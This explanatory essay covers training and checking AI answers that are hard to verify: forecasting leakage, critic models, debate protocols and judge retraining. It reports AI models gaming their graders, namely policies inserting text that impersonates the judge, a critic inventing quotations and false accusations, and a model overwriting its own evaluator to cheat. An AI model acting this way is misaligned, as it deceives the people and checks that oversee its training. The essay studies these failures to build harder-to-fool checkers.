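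Training questions can also leak information about the answers to a test. Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but a training question about the autumn may reveal how something turned out in the spring. Some of the improvement could come from this, but the published results don't show how much.

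A developer can rule out leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. This makes training slow, and even testing takes time. For example, a new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days.

### Questions that resolve too late, or never

The questions people most want help with take much longer than fifty days to resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Scores on these questions may not show how well a model forecasts the next ten years.

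Human forecasters have the same problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term questions could be scored by mid-2025, and that the two groups did equally well on them overall. By the formula above, 38 independent questions with a true probability of 70% would reliably expose only errors of about 40 percentage points or more. More participants wouldn't help much, because they would all face the same 38 outcomes. The institute had brought the participants together to forecast risks through the end of the century, and those questions remain open.

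Before the outcomes are known, developers can check whether a model's long-term forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2028. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions running to 2028 and found that one measure of inconsistency, the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecasts, improved by 44%. They cite earlier evidence that consistent models also tend to forecast well. But if training rewarded consistency, a model could easily earn the reward without forecasting well, since a forecaster who is certain that nothing will change can be perfectly consistent.

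Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among the cases where they underestimated AI. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI after 18 months and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had nearly all underestimated its progress. Repeated misses in one direction are harder to attribute to luck, although these errors are not independent, since they all depend on how fast AI improves.

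Some forecasting questions never resolve. For example, a town council may ask whether its costs will fall if it buys electric buses. If it doesn't buy them, nobody can score the forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

If the council buys the buses and its costs fall, the forecast looks good, but cheaper diesel might have lowered costs just as much without them. The council wanted to know what difference the buses would make, and it can never observe the same years without them. According to Alexander, the institute is studying such causal questions with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what difference the decision made.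 They can then score causal forecasts properly, but only forecasts about the game. To apply the results to the real world, they would have to assume that the gap in quality between a model's ordinary and causal forecasts is about the same there.

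## Ways to make a wrong answer more expensive

Waiting for the outcome makes a forecast hard to fake, but essays and most advice have no clear outcome to wait for. A developer who wants to train on such answers has to make the checker harder to fool in some other way. If what training produces depends on how hard it is to seem correct compared with being correct, a checker that is harder to fool should move policies towards right answers. That happened when researchers tested answers on renamed copies of a problem, used a stronger model to grade answers against rubrics, or mixed in a trusted checker. But only some problems can be renamed, and the other two methods need a better checker than the one the developer started with. Critics and debate are attempts to create a better checker by using a strong model's abilities to help a weaker judge.

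Making correct answers harder to fake is not enough if it also becomes harder to be right. A judge that rejects every answer can't be fooled, but a policy can't learn from it because right and wrong answers get the same reward.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out flaws to the judge. Confirming a flaw often takes less work than finding it. In the bus report, a councillor who hears that the subsidy has expired can confirm this without checking the other 59 claims.

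In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The researchers judged about the same share of people's criticisms valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so people were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. For summaries written by a model, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when people had the critiques. The critiques therefore made it harder for a flawed summary to win approval, but people who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

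A critic also has to put the flaw into words. To measure how well models did this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question, then compared two ways of picking the better one. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and the other used the most serious valid flaw that the model's critiques named. If the first way picks better answers, the model can spot problems that it doesn't explain. This happened with summaries and 3-SAT, but not with addition or reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, yet the gap between spotting and explaining stayed about the same. One harmless reason might be that a model recognises a careless writer's style without knowing what is wrong with a particular summary.

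These models are very old and learned by imitating human critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

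The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was involved, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment didn't train a policy against the critic.

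### Debate, and why honesty can win

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the critic becomes an opponent with something to gain. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, and one model's gain is the other's loss. If one model writes that electric buses would save the town money, its opponent might object that the price of the power connection is missing a zero. The judge then only has to look up that price.

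Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how much computation the honest side needs. Their simplest protocol for long arguments has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the argument.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and the first debater wins if it is correct.

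Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten random steps will find the mistake about one time in 100,000. An honest opponent can redo the steps one by one until it reaches the mistake, and the judge then has to check only that step. If the argument is correct, a dishonest opponent loses no matter which step it names. Extra computation doesn't help the dishonest side, because it can't make a wrong step correct.

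For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$ and the number of human judgments stays constant, even if the dishonest debater uses unlimited computation. Micali's guarantee fails against a faker with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't need an honest opponent. For debate to work, training has to produce that opponent.

A second protocol allows for judgments that people disagree on. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, a debater might claim that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, raters judge the study, and the debater loses if the share who see a flaw is too far from 75%. The right side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small changes in people's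 opinions.

Both results assume that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. If the argument supports a plan or another proposed solution, the theorem also doesn't count the work of finding that solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that such analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If raters reliably prefer exaggerated claims, a debate that follows their judgment will reward exaggeration. The paper's own analysis allows for people who carry out a check wrongly, but its guarantees depend on knowing how often they do. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, so it doesn't need an honest opponent, but it still relies on human judgment.

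### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Some arguments are too long to write out in full, so the original debate proposal let debaters split a claim into parts, choose one part to dispute, and split that part again. Halving a million steps 20 times leaves a single step, but the honest debater has to know at each split which half contains the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. Their simplified example uses a huge number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody can find. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.

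A judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. But in debates between people about physics, Barnes and Christiano found arguments harder to distinguish from honest ones. A dishonest debater can build them by repeatedly choosing a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Neither debater then knows where the argument fails. Honest arguments can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can always claim they contain a mistake somewhere.

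Christiano argued that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. That doesn't help when nobody can point it out. An argument with such a hidden flaw takes moderate work to build, but refuting it may take more computation than either side has.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the opponent a different task. The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error.

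Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate will be only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the next mistake in the same way, the estimator's error shrinks to about 1 point. A prover that can't locate the flaw therefore gains very little. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

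This protection makes honest arguments harder to win with, because the estimator can express slight doubt about every part of one. The argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

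for a small number $\rho$. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10, so a 1% doubt about each can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is only that most of them do, $\rho$ is 4.

With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest prover earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For three levels, that minimum is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. The estimator must be precise enough to keep a dishonest prover's gains well below that reward, and the bound on the estimator's work grows with the square of the precision required. All else being equal, the bound is about 1,500 times larger when $\rho$ is 10 than when it is 4.

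The protocol rejects a true answer if every available argument for it is unstable. In such cases it has a low false positive rate but also a low true positive rate. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability wrongly.

### What debate does to judges

The theory doesn't show that real judges can follow a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded people's opinions before and after the debate, so that existing knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debating. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead heard a single expert argue for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance easily explains. Debate helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and according to the paper's title, weaker AI models did not correct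 their judgments through debate.

Debate also depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges better when they argued for what they had said they believed. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. When debaters spoke in turn, judges also favoured whoever spoke second. If a model's beliefs are correct, its advantage in arguing for them favours honesty, but the ratings suggest that a judge who rewards clear writing could undo that advantage.

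### What debate does to training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without access to the right answers. In one version the judge received only the solution, while in the other it also received a critique written by the model being trained. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The table also includes a version that used the known answers to check solutions.

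| Checker during training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, so a developer who didn't know the right answers would have had to guess when to stop.

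With the judge alone, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluation shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Neither change occurred under debate, although the policy still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

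Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Its verdicts then tracked correctness best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues had found without training.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training still led it to solve the problems and reach nearly the same peak accuracy. They suggest that it was easier to win by ignoring the instruction than by following it. The same thing happened without a critic, but only debate kept accuracy from falling afterwards. An instruction is a mild test, though, because misbehaviour learned in training may be harder to remove.

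The critic can fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing very long critiques, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. The critic also stopped conceding when a solution was right, even when told to concede, because it got no reward for doing so. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. A critic can therefore lower the acceptance rate of right answers as well as wrong ones, and it helps training only if the rate falls more for wrong answers.

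In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but critics increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. The policy could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers had limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think these differences matter, but nobody has isolated the cause.

They also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, using the known answers. Progress was slow, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task. This resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues found between spotting a flaw and explaining it, but here progress may also have been slow because the judge was hard to persuade.

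### Explanations that a weak checker can follow

Developers can also train the policy to give explanations of its answers that a weak checker can follow. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, rewarding only correct answers left people unconvinced by many of the explanations. Better explanations would make right answers easier to accept, which could help even if wrong answers remained just as easy to pass off as correct.

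Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained models to write solutions a small model could evaluate. The training used an adversarial game, as debate does, but Elasky and colleagues point out that its aim was legible reasoning, which can still lead to a false conclusion.

Requiring a clear format is not enough. Kenton and colleagues told their solver to divide each solution into numbered steps of limited length, without adding a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the solver used capacity on meeting the format that it needed for the mathematics. If so, the format made correct solutions harder to produce without making wrong ones much harder to fake.

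### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

A developer who finds an answer that fools the judge can train the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short pieces of text that fool a judge, then retrained the judge on them. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs accounted for much of the original average. Across two sets of problems, accepted wrong answers had caused eight collapses, and the retrained judge prevented all of them.

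The researchers then repeated the search against the retrained judge and found new pieces of text that passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. In the original search, they had found text that passed more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. Retraining therefore made faking harder but not impossible. The remaining tricks probably matter most on hard questions, where few honest answers pass.

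Several other changes in the survey helped in narrower settings:

- Fixing the graders for tasks in which models use software tools cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, without changing how often models completed the tasks.
- Training a judge on incomplete answers labelled as wrong cut its acceptance of a known set of tricks to 0.1%. The researchers did not test this judge during reinforcement learning.
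- One small model could overwrite its own evaluator, and its rate of cheating reached 99.9%. Researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that went with shortcuts, and made training reinforce answers less if they showed it. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

A stronger judge can also lead to better fakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies learned to exploit ordinary judges of every size. Judges that reasoned before deciding were harder to exploit, but policies trained against them also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a public test of creative writing, which would have looked like success to anyone relying on the same kind of judge.

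### A few reliable checks

Checking every answer reliably may be too expensive, so some developers grade mostly with the policy's own answers, rewarding whichever one it gives most often. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers to a problem. Three are "12", which is wrong, one is right, and the other twelve are wrong and all different. Rewarding "12" misgrades only four answers, the three 12s and the right one.

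Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. But the policy can earn this reward by giving the same answer repeatedly, even if that answer is wrong. In another training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

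One remedy is to ask for a Lean proof of the most common answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the known answers. Two other models did about as well with either method. The proofs came from the system mentioned earlier, which translates answers into Lean automatically and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Perhaps its mistakes did little harm because they depended on translation errors, which are difficult for a policy to cause on purpose.

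Which questions are checked also matters. In one study in the survey, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Even an unreliable check can be useful, as long as it doesn't alone determine which answers are accepted. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers a checking tool approved were right. Training still did better than with ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons when the researchers used the tool's verdicts to give some answers extra weight in the vote, but it got worse when they used the tool to discard answers outright.

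### Tasks that do not divide into checkable parts

Debate and proof checking work best if a judge can settle a question by checking a small part of it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is possible for much alignment research. For example, someone assessing whether a new model is safe may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately modified model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about this even after the assessment has been broken into smaller questions, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

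The parts also have to be recombined, and the error with the ten safety studies that shared an assumption was in that step. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols cannot combine uncertain findings that depend on each other in this way.

Prover-estimator debate partly meets this objection, because the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, not just for each subclaim. Its probabilities could reflect that ten studies are likely to be right or wrong together. But the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The estimator would also have to detect the shared assumption.

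A developer could instead train a model on tasks that are easy to check and hope that its accuracy and honesty carry over to the rest. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns to design new experiments to test honesty. The two tasks seem related, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn to predict bad measurements. The developer would also need a reliable way to judge the new experiments to confirm that the skill has carried over, and they used the easier task because they didn't have one.

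Bowkis and colleagues think models already write well because people can judge most writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. They consider this a better explanation than the one some people give, that training on checkable tasks improves other work.

There is some evidence that habits carry over, but it concerns bad habits. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who observed that learning to hack rewards can lead to broader misalignment. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned from examples of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The task stayed the same, so this result shows that a habit can survive a change of training method, but not that it spreads to different work.

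Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using finished research to test whether good habits carry over, by having models attempt it after training on various checkable tasks. Older models would be useful for this because more of the solutions appeared after their training data ends.
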